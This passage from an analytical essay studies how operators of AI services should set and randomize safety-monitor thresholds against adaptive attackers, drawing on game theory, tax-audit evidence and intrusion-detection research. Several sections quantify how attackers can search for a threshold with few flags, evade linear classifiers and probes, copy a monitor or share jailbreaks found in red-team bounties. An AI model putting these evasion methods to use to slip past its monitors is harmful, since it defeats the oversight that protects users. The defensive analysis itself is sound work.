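These attackers are also much harder to deter. At the threshold of 3.03, which made plain attacks unprofitable, a toned-down attack still has an expected value of about 4. The 83% figure therefore applies only to people who must attack at full strength or not at all.

A higher penalty can make attackers more cautious without a lower threshold. If p rises from 2 to 10 and the threshold stays at 3.15, the most profitable attack aims at 1.79. Lowering the threshold to 2.58 would have about the same effect but add 4,190 false alarms. However, the harsher penalty also falls on harmless users whom the monitor flags by mistake.

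### Spanish companies and a tax threshold

There is good evidence from taxation that people gather just below a known cut-off. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) studies a Spanish tax office that monitors only companies reporting more than €6 million in annual revenue. The office has more auditors per company than the rest of the tax authority, but tax rates and procedures are the same on both sides of the cut-off, so companies just above it differ from those just below mainly in how closely auditors watch them.

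The threshold stayed at €6 million from 1995 to 2007. For those years, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez had financial statements from more than 80% of registered businesses with revenues between €3 million and €9 million. They estimated how many companies would have reported each level of revenue without the threshold, and compared these estimates with the actual numbers. Significantly more companies than expected reported revenue just below €6 million.

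On average, companies reduced their reported revenue by €94,000, or about 1.6%, but those that moved below the line reduced it by somewhere between €276,000 and €520,000. The difference suggests that many companies with a reason to move didn't, perhaps because hiding revenue creates burdens such as keeping a second set of books.

At least some of the response was false reporting rather than companies actually selling less. Companies just below the line reported higher material costs and lower wages, relative to revenue, than companies just above it. Overstating materials and understating wages are both ways to evade tax. If the companies had only produced less, both ratios should have shifted in the same direction at the line.

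The bunching was stronger among manufacturers and wholesalers than among shops and restaurants. Sales to other businesses leave more paperwork, which makes an extra auditor more effective, so these companies had more to gain from avoiding the office. Attackers may likewise have the most reason to stay below an AI monitor's threshold when the review that follows a flag is good at finding out what they were doing.

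The monitoring still worked on the companies above the line. Their reported taxable profit margins averaged about 6%, compared with 5% for companies below it, and the gap persisted far from the threshold, where bunching can't explain it. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimated that extending the stricter monitoring to smaller companies would bring large net benefits. They could recommend a lower threshold because they had estimated what closer monitoring would achieve, which the number of companies just below the line doesn't show.

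Companies know the Spanish threshold exactly and can choose what revenue to report. Attackers on an AI service know less about the threshold and have less control over their scores, so those scores would probably spread out below the threshold instead of clustering just under it.

### When the attack rate depends on the monitoring

The expected-cost rule takes the base rate as an input, but if attackers respond to monitoring, the base rate depends partly on the monitoring itself. Economists study this with *inspection games*, in which one side decides whether to check and the other decides whether to break the rules.

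Suppose the invented service sets its threshold at 3 and sends flags to human reviewers instead of blocking anything. The service loses one unit for each review and 100 for each missed attack, and the attackers have r = 10 and p = 2. If all 100 attack, about 6% of flags are genuine. Reading a flag is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is genuine exceeds 1%, so the reviewers read them all. That catches 84% of attacks, which is just enough to deter the attackers, so they stop. Then no flag is genuine and the reviewers have no reason to keep reading, but when they stop, the attackers return.

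Attackers and reviewers can settle only where neither gains by changing what they do. Here, that happens when attackers launch about 16 attacks a day, which makes exactly 1% of flags genuine, and reviewers read about 99% of flags, which lowers the overall detection rate to 83%.

The number of attacks in this balance depends on the reviewers' costs. If reviews cost half as much, attacks fall to about eight a day. Doubling the attackers' penalty leaves attacks at 16 a day, because the reviewers respond by reading only 85% of the flags.

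*Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) works out the general case. If opportunities to offend are so rare that monitoring isn't worthwhile even when people take every one, nobody monitors and everyone with an opportunity offends. Otherwise, offences settle at the rate where the expected harm from not monitoring equals the cost of monitoring. A monitor that could commit to a checking rate in advance would do better, because it could check slightly more often than the deterring rate and prevent all offences. In the example, committing to read every flag would cost about 1,350 units a day, compared with about 1,620 without the commitment.

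An automated threshold makes such a promise easier to keep, since software keeps checking even when it finds nothing. But a company can break the promise by recalculating the threshold from recent catches. After successful deterrence there are few attacks to count, so the expected-cost rule gives a higher threshold, and attacking becomes profitable again. An operator who relies on deterrence should therefore keep the threshold fixed even when the monitor has caught nobody for months.

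Another reason to keep checking is to notice when the risk rises. In Che and colleagues' full model, the risk changes over time and the monitor learns about it only from the offences it detects. A far-sighted monitor therefore checks more than the current risk justifies. Potential offenders expect this and offend less. The advantage disappears if they can see the same detection records, because they then know when the monitor's estimate of the risk is lowest.

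A weak monitor can increase the number of attacks. Suppose every user of a company network might be tempted to attack, and all face the same costs and payoffs. With no monitor, staff make random checks, which are worthwhile only if at least 1% of users are attacking, so the attack rate settles at 1%. Now suppose the company adds a monitor that catches 70% of attacks and almost never raises a false alarm. This isn't enough to deter anyone, so staff still have to check some unflagged users. Those checks are worthwhile only if at least 1% of unflagged users are attacking. Because the monitor has already flagged 70% of the attackers, that requires about 3.3% of all users to be attacking. If caught attacks still do some damage, the company is worse off than without the monitor.

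Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu reach the same conclusion about badly configured firewalls and intrusion detectors. They also found that two badly configured tools can each help alone but do worse together than one would by itself. Choosing the best settings prevents this, and the best firewall setting is more lenient when a detector sits behind it. According to their summary, Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2005), in *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture*, found that an intrusion detector is worth having only if it deters hackers.

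That result depends on having enough potential attackers to justify random checks. Random checks wouldn't be worthwhile on a public AI service where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, but a monitor that deters nobody can still be useful there because it stops attacks that would otherwise go through.

### When the simpler calculation is good enough

The game-theoretic method needs more information than the expected-cost rule, so it matters how much worse the simpler rule performs. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003) argue in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems* that decision theory, which includes the expected-cost rule, suits many kinds of classification software but is fundamentally limited for intrusion detection because hackers react to a detector's settings.

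*Configuration of Detection Software* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2004), a later version covering fraud detection in general, found that companies have lower costs under most circumstances when they use game theory rather than decision theory. Decision theory often makes the detector either too sensitive or not sensitive enough. Both errors can occur in the invented service, even if the operator estimates the base rate and costs correctly. With r = 10 and p = 2, the rule's threshold of 3.15 is slightly too high to deter anyone, and the daily cost is 2,800 instead of 1,210. With p = 10, a threshold of just under 4 would deter everyone with about 32 false alarms, so a threshold of 3.15 produces about 780 unnecessary ones.

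Cavusoglu and Raghunathan identify one case where decision theory does at least as well as game theory, which is when the company and the fraudsters choose at the same time and the two methods recommend similar settings. This is probably because the equilibrium of a simultaneous game isn't the best outcome the company could get, so a company that ignores the game and chooses a nearby setting can do better. That case doesn't cover an operator whose attackers can find the threshold before they act. In the first example above, the two methods' thresholds differ by only 0.12, but one deters every attacker and the other deters none.

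Cavusoglu and Raghunathan also point out that game theory requires each kind of user's gains and losses, which are hard to estimate, while decision theory requires only the probability of fraud, which is easier to estimate. That is an advantage, but a company measures this probability under its present threshold. If a new threshold would change who attacks, the old probability is the wrong input for choosing it.

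A sensible compromise is to start with the expected-cost threshold and then calculate the ratio of gain (r) to loss (p) at which it stops deterring attackers. At a threshold of 3.15, the 80% detection rate deters anyone whose gain is less than about four times their loss. If new accounts are easy to get and the help is valuable, most serious attackers will be far above that ratio, and the operator can ignore deterrence. If many attackers are close to it, a slightly lower threshold may be worth the extra false alarms.

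### Different thresholds for different targets and times

So far, every attack has had the same target. When attackers can choose where to attack, using one threshold for every target is wasteful. Laszka and colleagues modelled a defender with several computer systems, each with its own detector, and an attacker who can attack any combination of them. An alarm on any attacked system stops the whole attack. The attacker knows all the thresholds and chooses the combination with the highest expected damage.

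They proved that, under the best thresholds, every system belongs to at least one combination that the attacker would be willing to choose. If the attacker had no interest in some system, that system would have more protection than it needs, and the defender could raise its threshold slightly to reduce false alarms at no extra risk.

In a small example with three systems, using the best single threshold for all of them led to losses at least 8% higher than using a separate threshold for each. In a model of a water network with 18 sensors monitoring 168 pipes, losses were at least 18% higher. Choosing each system's threshold without considering the others also did worse than choosing them together.

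The same reasoning applies to an AI service that covers several subjects. Suppose half of the invented service's exchanges are about a subject where a missed attack is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and half are about one where it is as bad as 100. The 100 attackers want to do as much damage as possible and can choose either subject, but can't change their scores. The best single threshold is 2.58, and all the attackers choose the more dangerous subject. With separate thresholds, the best choices are about 2.40 for the dangerous subject and 4.13 for the other, which make the expected damage from an attack the same in both. The total harm from missed attacks and false alarms is a third higher with the single threshold than with separate ones.

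This example probably exaggerates the benefit, because most real attackers want something in particular. Somebody who wants to write fraudulent e-mails won't switch to biological weapons just because the threshold there is higher. A threshold of 4.13 would miss more than half of the attacks from people interested only in the less dangerous subject. Setting thresholds this way therefore makes sense only across targets that the same attackers would regard as substitutes.

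The damage an attack can do may also vary over time. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) models attacks on a water supply, which do more damage when people are using more water. The detector takes longer to notice an attack when its threshold is higher, and the attacker chooses when to start. With a penalty of 8 for a false alarm, the best fixed threshold gave a total loss of 181.86. Letting the threshold change during the day reduced this to 138.88, even with a penalty of 10 for each change. The damage from the worst attack fell from 99 to 39. When the penalty for each change was 45 or more, keeping the threshold fixed was best.

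A later version, *A game-theoretic approach for selecting optimal time-dependent thresholds for anomaly detection* (Ghafouri, Laszka and colleagues, 2019), used six weeks of water-quality measurements from an American utility and let the attacker choose among six strengths of contamination. The best fixed threshold gave a loss of 222.45, and the best changing threshold gave 187.72, about 16% less. The most damaging attack against the fixed threshold used the second-highest strength, because the strongest contamination did more damage per minute but the detector would have caught it sooner. Someone toning down a request to an AI model faces the same choice between doing more harm and avoiding detection.

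Ghafouri and colleagues also compared thresholds designed for attackers alone with thresholds designed for an equal mix of attackers and random faults, such as burst pipes. Thresholds designed for attackers did almost as well on the mix as those designed for the mix, which did very poorly against attackers alone. Faults can happen at any time, so preparing for them means spreading detection effort across the day, but an attacker waits until detection is weakest. If indiscriminate attackers on an AI service behave like random faults, an operator who doesn't know what share of attackers adapt should assume a higher share rather than a lower one. This result comes from one simulated water supply, though, and the advantage of planning for adaptive attackers could be smaller on a service where adapting makes attacks much weaker.

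In all these models, the attacker knows the thresholds from the start. Laszka and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs's principle, an old security rule that a defender should assume the enemy knows how the system works. This assumption may be too cautious if finding the threshold takes thousands of attempts. The models also give each target only one threshold at a time. Lisý and colleagues criticize Cavusoglu's models for the same limitation, since the company can choose at random whether to inspect an incident but not which operating point to use.

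## How many attempts it takes to find a threshold

The operator can estimate how many times an attacker must probe the monitor to find its threshold. If ten attempts are enough, the operator should assume that every serious attacker knows the threshold. Most attackers will give up before making 200,000 attempts, so a threshold that takes that many to find may work well for a long time, even if an attacker who knew it could easily stay below it.

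### Halving the range

The search is easiest when an attacker can set the intensity exactly, see at once whether the monitor flagged an attempt, and lose nothing when it did. Suppose the threshold could be at any of 1,000 levels. The attacker tries the middle one. A flag means the threshold is in the lower half, and a pass means it is in the upper half, so either result leaves 500 possibilities. The second attempt leaves 250, and after ten attempts only one is left. No other method can guarantee finding the threshold in fewer attempts, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish at most 512 possibilities.

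Finding the threshold takes an attacker 20 attempts when the score has a million levels and 10 when it has 1,000, so a finely graded score gives hardly any protection.

### When flags are expensive

About half the attempts in this search raise a flag, so finding one level among 1,000 triggers about five flags. An attacker who loses an account with each flag may prefer a search with more attempts and fewer flags.

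Mathematicians know this trade-off as the egg-drop puzzle, in which a drop corresponds to an attacker's attempt and a broken egg to a flag. *The Egg-Drop Numbers* (Boardman, 2004) asks how many drops it takes to be sure of finding the lowest floor of a 36-storey building from which an egg breaks, given two eggs that can be reused until they break. The answer is eight. The first drop is from floor 8. If the egg breaks, the second egg has to be dropped from each floor in turn, starting at floor 1. If the first egg keeps surviving, the next drops are from floor 15, then floor 21, and so on, with each step one floor shorter to make up for the drop already used.

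The general formula comes from counting. Any search produces a string of passes and flags. If two possible thresholds would produce the same string, the attacker can't tell them apart, so there can't be more distinguishable thresholds than strings. With q attempts and at most k flags, the number of strings is

C(q,0) + C(q,1) + … + C(q,k)

where C(q,i) is the number of ways to place i flags among q attempts. Boardman proves that a well-planned search reaches this limit. (His own formula leaves out the first term, which is always 1, because he counts floors, and 36 floors allow 37 possible answers.)

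| Flags the attacker can afford | Attempts for 1,000 levels | Attempts for 100 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 99 |
| 2 | 45 | 14 |
| 3 | 19 | 9 |
| 4 | 13 | 8 |
| 5 | 11 | 7 |
| No limit | 10 | 7 |

With 1,000 levels, an attacker who can tolerate only one flag has to start at the lowest level and go up one at a time, which can take 999 attempts. A second flag cuts this to 45, and each extra flag after that saves much less. *An O(log N) Time Algorithm for the Generalized Egg Dropping Problem* (2026) gives a general rule that the limit on flags stops adding attempts, at the latest, when the attacker can tolerate as many flags as a binary search needs halvings. That number is ten here, although eight flags are enough for exactly 1,000 levels.

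The table assumes that the attacker can use every allowed flag during the search. An attacker who loses an account with each flag, and needs one left for the attack itself, must start with three accounts to run the 45-attempt search.

The last column gives the number of attempts needed if the attacker only wants to know the threshold to within ten levels. Accepting this lower precision saves only three attempts if the attacker can be flagged any number of times, but 900 if it can be flagged only once.

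The best search for an attacker depends on how much they lose with each attempt and each flag. Suppose they lose 2 per flag, as in earlier examples, and 0.01 per attempt. Over 1,000 levels, an attacker who risks one flag can lose up to 12, mostly from attempts. They lose at most 4.45 if they risk two flags and at most 6.19 if they risk three. With halving, they lose about 10 on average, nearly all of it from flags. If each point of score is worth 2.5 to the attacker, an attack just below a threshold of 3.15 is worth 7.9, so the first successful attack more than makes up for the losses from the two-flag search. If they lose 10 per flag instead of 2, they lose about 20 with the best search, and three attacks make up for it. When attackers can control their scores this well, the operator should follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that they know the threshold.

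These counts also hold only if the operator never forgives a flag. *Two eggs any style* (2022) analyzes two variants of the puzzle. In one, the number of eggs resets whenever an egg survives. A service that closes an account only after two flags in a row has the same rule, and an attacker could search 1,000 levels in 14 attempts instead of 45. In the other, each surviving egg adds another. An attacker who started with one allowed flag and gained another with every pass would need 13 attempts instead of 999. Forgiveness helps harmless users whom the monitor flags by mistake, but an operator who relies on a limit on flags to slow the search should check how quickly accounts regain allowed flags.

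### Unreliable answers

So far we have assumed that every answer the attacker gets is correct. But an attacker who rewords a request may misjudge how intense the new version is, or mistake an ordinary poor response for a silent fallback. *Noisy searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021) studies a search in which each answer is wrong with a fixed probability e, independently of the others.

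The searcher weights each possible threshold by how likely it is, given the answers so far. After each new answer, the searcher raises the weights on one side of the tested level and lowers those on the other, but never reduces any to zero, because the answer might be wrong. The searcher then tests a level with about half the total weight on each side.

The number of attempts depends on how much each answer reveals. A reliable yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information. An answer with error rate e carries 1 − H(e) bits, where

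H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

is the *binary entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the answer is. Finding one level among 1,000 takes about ten bits. At e = 0.1, each answer carries 0.53 bits, so the search takes about 19 attempts. At e = 0.3 it carries 0.12 bits and the search takes about 84. At e = 0.5 the answers are coin tosses and no number of attempts is enough.

These figures leave out the extra attempts the searcher needs to be confident in the result. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) quotes a 1974 formula by Burnashev and Zigangirov that includes them. For 95% confidence, the formula gives an average of about 33 attempts at an error rate of 10% and 131 at 30%. Since roughly half the attempts still trigger flags, even a 10% error rate raises the number of flags from about five to about 16. An attacker who loses 2 with every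 flag would lose about 32 instead of 10.

The operator can't count on this much delay, because the errors may not be independent. If a monitor gives the same request the same score every time, the attacker learns nothing by repeating it and has to vary the wording. But a wording that passes once will then pass every time, so an attacker who needs only one can stop there, without knowing where the threshold is.

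### When the chance of a flag rises gradually

A fixed error rate is also unrealistic. A request far below the threshold almost never triggers a flag and one far above it almost always does, but near the threshold the result is close to chance. Karp and Kleinberg proposed a model of this in 2007, which Gretta and Price describe in terms of coins. The searcher has n coins, sorted by their unknown probabilities of landing heads, and wants to find where those probabilities cross a target. For an attacker, each coin is a level of intensity and heads is a flag. Pharmacologists face the same problem when they look for the dose of a substance that kills half of a population.

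Karp and Kleinberg showed that the number of attempts needed is proportional to (log n)/ε², where n is the number of levels and ε is how far the probability of a flag may be from the target. Doubling n adds little to the search, but halving ε quadruples the number of attempts, because it takes far more attempts to distinguish an 18% chance of a flag from a 20% chance than from a 40% chance.

In the invented service, attackers whose actual scores vary around the intended ones do best against a threshold of 3.15 by aiming at 2.25, where the monitor catches about 18% of attacks. Suppose they search 1,000 levels for the one with this catch rate, to within 5 percentage points. By Gretta and Price's formula, they would need roughly 820 attempts in the worst case, where the chance of a flag is 13% at every level below the right one and 23% at every level above it. Getting within 2.5 points would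 take about 3,300 attempts. The search would be shorter in the invented service, because the chance of a flag rises smoothly from near 0% to near 100%.

Few attackers would want that much precision, though. An attack aimed at 2.25 has an expected value of 4.2, and attacks aimed anywhere from 1.8 to 2.7 have more than 90% of that value, even though the chance of a flag ranges from 9% to 33%. Finding a level in this range takes about 150 attempts in the worst case. Each attempt is also an attack, and one aimed at 2 has an expected value of about 4.1, so an attacker who starts low and works upward can profit throughout the search.

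The methods Karp and Kleinberg published come within a constant factor of the fewest attempts possible, but Gretta and Price estimate that the constant is very large. Ordinary halving, with each step repeated until the answer is clear, would need fewer attempts than either method unless the number of levels had about 100 billion digits. Gretta and Price's own method needed fewer attempts than repeated halving in simulations with 1,000 levels or more. With a billion levels, repeated halving needed 2.3 times as many. A defender who used the older methods to calculate how many attempts an attacker needs would greatly overestimate the number.

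### Many features at once

Real requests vary in many ways, such as wording, length and subject, rather than along a single scale, and an attacker can change several of these at once. Researchers therefore ask how many attempts it takes to find a request that passes the monitor and is nearly as useful as the one the attacker wanted to send.

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gave this problem its standard form. The attacker has an ideal item, such as the most persuasive version of a spam e-mail, and every change to it reduces its value to the attacker. The attacker knows which features the filter uses, can submit any combination of them, and learns from each attempt only whether the filter blocked it. The attacker starts with one item that passes and one that doesn't, and succeeds by finding an item that passes with close to the smallest possible loss of value.

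Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can feasibly find small changes that get an item past a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each feature and compares the total with a threshold. If the features can take any value, the attacker can get as close as they like to the smallest change that works, using a polynomial number of attempts (one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem). If each feature is only present or absent, like a word in an e-mail, it can be infeasible to work out whether a given feature matters at all. Even so, when every change counts equally, the attacker can find an item that needs at most twice as many changes as the best one.

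One study trained two linear spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and set each threshold to block 10% of legitimate mail. Simulated attackers could change any of 23,000 English words. The median successful run took 261,000 attempts against one filter and 119,000 against the other. When the attackers worked with only 1,000 words, the medians fell to between 9,000 and 25,000. More than half the time, the message the attacker found needed at most 17% more changes than the best possible message. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the search never started because the attacker couldn't find a single word that made a difference.

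Both filters blocked the same share of legitimate mail, but one took more than twice as many attempts to beat. The number of attempts therefore depends on more than the threshold. Lowd and Meek say the easier filter had more words with large weights, so fewer changes were enough to beat it. They also say that they designed their method to be easy to analyze, and that someone who knew about spam could succeed with far fewer attempts.

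*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to a larger family of classifiers, in which either the flagged items or the passing ones form a convex set. (A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.) This family includes linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that flag everything outside a sphere of normal behavior. The number of attempts needed to map the whole boundary of such a classifier can grow exponentially with the number of features. The paper showed that attackers can instead search directly for a passing item that is close to the one they ideally want to send.

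Nelson and colleagues proved that when the flagged set is convex, no method can guarantee success in fewer attempts than the larger of two numbers: the number of features, and the number of halvings needed to pin down the size of the smallest successful change. Suppose an attacker knows that this size is between 1 and 100 and wants to get within 10% of it. That takes six halvings, but with 1,000 features the attacker needs at least 1,000 attempts in the worst case. So when there are many features, their number matters much more than the precision of the search. Nelson and colleagues' own method needs a few thousand attempts in this example if the size of a change is the sum of the changes to each feature. If the attacker instead measures size by straight-line distance, the number of attempts can grow exponentially with the number of features.

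These theorems rely on assumptions that favor the attacker. Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the features and can submit any combination of values, and that the classifier doesn't change during the search or randomize its answers. They say these assumptions may not hold in every real setting, but show what a worst-case adversary could do.

The assumption that attackers control the features is the least realistic one for an AI service. A linear activation probe has the kind of boundary that Lowd and Meek's theorem covers, but its features are numbers inside the model. In an example that Cunningham and colleagues use to estimate computing costs, a probe reads 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, or about 188,000 numbers for every word or piece of a word. Attackers can't see these numbers or change them one at a time. They can only change the text, which changes thousands of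 the numbers together in ways that are hard to predict. The theorems therefore don't show that an attacker could beat such a probe in a practical number of attempts. The probe may still be unsafe, because attackers can copy a disguise that worked for someone else.

### Copying the whole rule

An attacker could also try to build a copy of the monitor and test attacks on the copy, where flags have no consequences. Vorobeychik and Li (2014) proved in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* that if a defender can efficiently learn a classification rule from data, an attacker can efficiently reverse-engineer it to any desired accuracy.

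In the proof, the defender learned the rule from items with labels such as "spam" and "not spam". The attacker collects similar items and labels them with the defender's own decisions. The defender's rule fits these labels perfectly, so a method that can learn rules of that type from any set of data will find it, or something very close to it. The defender has already shown that such a method exists. In tests on e-mails from the energy company Enron, Vorobeychik and Li found that copying worked much better against the more accurate of two common types of classifier. Switching at random between classifiers leaves some error in the copy.

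The theorem requires the attacker to see many of the monitor's decisions, whereas Lowd and Meek's requires the attacker to choose each item freely. The attacker must also be able to describe items by the same features as the defender, and needs a method that reliably learns the type of rule the defender uses. Vorobeychik and Li treat efficient learning as a requirement for any practical defender. Companies do train large language models as classifiers, but nobody has proved that their training methods find nearly the best rule for every set of data, as the theorem requires.

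The guaranteed accuracy is also an average over whatever items the attacker collects, which can be misleading when flags are rare. With a threshold of 3.15, the invented service flags about 893 of its million daily exchanges. A copy that never flagged anything would be useless, yet it would agree with the monitor 99.91% of the time. The attacker would need about 112,000 exchanges of ordinary traffic to see 100 flags. Collecting more suspicious items would be quicker, but the attacker would again have to bear the consequences of being flagged.

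### What testers needed against Anthropic's classifiers

The best public figures on search effort against AI monitors come from Cunningham and colleagues, who paid outside testers to attack four versions of Anthropic's classifiers. They counted a serious vulnerability when a single method got answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, and each answer was at least half as detailed as the one from a model without safeguards.

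| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 100,000 attempts | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0–3.2 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1–3.2 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3–2.1 |
| Final system | 1 | about 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01–2.8 |

The ranges are calculated from the counts by assuming that discoveries are independent, rare events, and they overlap heavily. If the final system were no harder to break than the oldest, there would be about a 15% chance of finding one vulnerability or none in its share of the attempts. The evidence of improvement is somewhat better for the three newer systems together, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If they did not really differ from the oldest system, a count that low would occur about 4% of the time.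 The true uncertainty is probably larger than the ranges show, because a skilled tester who finds one vulnerability is more likely to find another.

Even a real difference between the systems wouldn't show the effect of a threshold, because the four systems used different classifiers and guarded several different Claude models. For the last two, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum bounty to $35,000, increased the rewards for the most general attacks, and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. Some of these changes would have made testers more productive, so the rates may understate how good the newer systems are. Isolating the threshold's effect would require running the same test on one system at two thresholds, and at these rates it would take millions of attempts to see a clear difference.

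Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one successful tester reported spending 30. The 30 hours are an example of how quickly a search can succeed, but the total is a better guide to the average time per success because it includes the testers who failed. With only one success, that average could be anywhere from about 310 hours to nearly 69,000. At $50 an hour, that is between $16,000 and $3.4 million, which is too wide a range to tell whether a determined hobbyist could afford a success or only a government could.

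Paid testers in the bounty program took an average of 33 hours to find a serious vulnerability in the two-stage system, and none found a method that got it to answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. Experts outside the program did find such methods, with substantial effort and automated tools. The effort required therefore depends on who is searching, and an operator worried about well-equipped attackers shouldn't rely on the paid testers' average.

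Cunningham and colleagues counted attempts only from users who had more than 5% of their requests refused by the classifiers, to exclude people using the access for something else. The 198,000 attempts on the final system must therefore have triggered at least 9,900 refusals. Testers were expected to trigger refusals and presumably lost nothing by it. An attacker who lost 2 per refusal, as in the invented service, would lose nearly 20,000 over the search, about the gain from 2,000 successful attacks worth 10 each. This isn't an estimate of the losses in a real search, because careful attackers would make more attempts and accept fewer flags, as in the egg-drop puzzle. But it suggests that against a good classifier, the loss per flag may matter more than the price of an attempt.

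Training a model against a monitor's verdict can also teach the model to produce whatever the monitor fails to flag, so a search doesn't need a person to direct it.

Attackers can also share the results of a search. If one person spends 1,736 hours on a method and a thousand people use it, the work averages less than two hours per user. An operator who compares the effort of a search with the gain from a single attack will therefore overestimate the protection, unless each attacker has to search alone. Moving the threshold forces attackers to repeat only part of the work. Those who had been scoring just below 3.15 have to find the new value, which may take ten attempts or a few dozen, but a disguise that scores 1 still passes at a threshold of 2.58 or 2.

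## Randomizing the threshold

An attacker who has found a fixed threshold can keep requests just below it. If the operator draws the threshold at random for each exchange, a request that scores 3 may pass now and raise a flag an hour later. Even an attacker who knows the distribution doesn't know the next draw, and has to choose between a weak attack that nearly always passes and a strong one that often fails. The drawback is that low draws raise many false alarms, and high draws miss more attacks from people who never adapted to the threshold.

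### The operating-point game

In the game that Lisý and colleagues built from their password-guessing case, one defender faces ordinary and adaptive attackers. Ordinary attackers ignore the threshold, and the ROC curve gives the share of them that the detector catches. The defender chooses a threshold t, an adaptive attacker chooses an attack intensity a, and the attack passes if a is no higher than t.

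An adaptive attacker gains r(a) if the attack passes, loses p if the detector catches it, and gets zero by staying away. The defender always pays for false alarms and for missed ordinary attacks:

c(t) = false positive rate × cost of a false alarm + miss rate × cost of a miss

If an adaptive attack passes, the defender's total loss also includes the loss from that miss, multiplied by the ratio of adaptive attackers to ordinary ones. Attackers don't care about the defender's false alarms, so the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed.

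Now let the defender draw t at random, and let D(a) be the probability that the draw falls below a. The attacker's expected gain from intensity a is

(1 − D(a)) × r(a) − D(a) × p

and it is zero or less when D(a) is at least r(a) / (r(a) + p). This is the earlier deterrence formula, applied separately at every intensity. Under a fixed threshold, the chance of being caught jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, and everything below that point is safe. A random threshold can make the chance rise in step with the gain, so that no intensity is worth choosing.

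Lisý and colleagues work through a small case. Thresholds run from 0, which flags everything, to 1, which flags nothing. The false positive rate is 1 − t, and the detection rate for ordinary attacks is twice that, up to 100%. False alarms and misses both have a cost of 1, and there are two adaptive attackers for each ordinary one. An adaptive attack gains 1 + t if it passes and loses 1 if it fails. (Zero intensity counts as no attack.)

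Without adaptive attackers, the best threshold is 1/2. It catches every ordinary attack and flags half of the harmless items, for a loss of 0.5. Adaptive attackers who know the threshold attack at intensity 1/2 and always get through, which raises the loss by 2. The only fixed threshold that stops them is 0, which has a loss of 1.

Putting r(t) = 1 + t and p = 1 into the formula gives D(t) = (1 + t)/(2 + t) up to t = 1/2. At the bottom of the range this is 1/2, so the defender flags everything half the time. By t = 1/2 it has risen to 3/5, so another tenth of the probability is spread over the thresholds in between. The remaining 40% goes on t = 1/2, because no higher threshold is cheaper once the adaptive attackers have left. The cost is

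0.5 × 1 + ∫ (1 − t)/(2 + t)² dt + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.077 + 0.2 = 0.777

where the integral runs from 0 to 1/2.

| Policy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Always 1/2 (best if nobody adapted) | 2.5 |
| Always 0 (flag everything) | 1 |
| 0 for 60% of draws, 1/2 for 40% | 0.80 |
| 0 for 56%, 1/4 for 4%, 1/2 for 40% | 0.789 |
| The full distribution | 0.777 |

Lisý and colleagues use this case to prove that the exact optimum can require infinitely many thresholds, since adding another one always lowers the cost a little. But two thresholds already achieve nine-tenths of the possible reduction. They also prove that a moderately fine grid is always nearly as good as the optimum. If the cost of missed adaptive attacks rises steadily with intensity and the ordinary cost curve has a simple shape, 120 thresholds are enough to keep the error below 5%.

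### A mix for the invented service

Deterring every attack would cause far too many false alarms for the invented service, because it would have to use very low thresholds on a million mostly harmless exchanges. Randomizing can still push attackers toward weaker attacks. Suppose all 100 attackers can set their scores exactly. Each point of score gains an attacker 2.5 and does as much harm as 25 false alarms. As before, an attacker who is caught loses 2. The best fixed threshold is then about 3.19. The attackers all score just below it, and the harm from their attacks plus the false alarms is equivalent to about 8,690 false alarms a day.

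Suppose the operator uses a threshold of 2.8 for 18% of exchanges and 3.6 for the rest. An attack that scores just below 2.8 always passes and is worth 7. An attack that scores just below 3.6 is worth 9 when it passes, but it fails 18% of the time, so its expected value is also 7. If the operator uses 2.8 slightly more often, attackers prefer to stay below 2.8. The mix raises about 595 false alarms a day, and the total cost falls 13%, to about 7,600.

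Lisý and colleagues also prove that the defender should never use a threshold whose ordinary cost alone exceeds the total cost of the best fixed threshold. Here that excludes every threshold below about 2.38, because the false alarms alone would number more than 8,690.

The saving depends on how many of the attackers adapt. If only 20 of the 100 do, the mix costs more than the best fixed threshold (about 4,420 versus 3,970), because its high draws miss more of the 80 who don't adapt. This mix breaks even when about 43 of the 100 adapt.

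The benefit of randomizing also depends on how well attackers can control their scores. If actual scores again vary around the intended ones with a standard deviation of 1, the best fixed threshold costs about 5,360 and the mix about 5,720. Even with a fixed threshold, these attackers face a chance of being caught that rises gradually as they aim for higher scores. Randomizing adds little to their uncertainty but still adds false alarms. This is a serious argument against randomizing for a monitor that scores free text.

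### Savings on real intrusion detectors

Lisý and colleagues tested their game on ROC curves from a real network intrusion detector. They gave false alarms a weight of 15, assumed equal numbers of adaptive and ordinary attackers, and set the penalty at 2 and the largest possible gain at 10. The defender could randomize among 11 thresholds.

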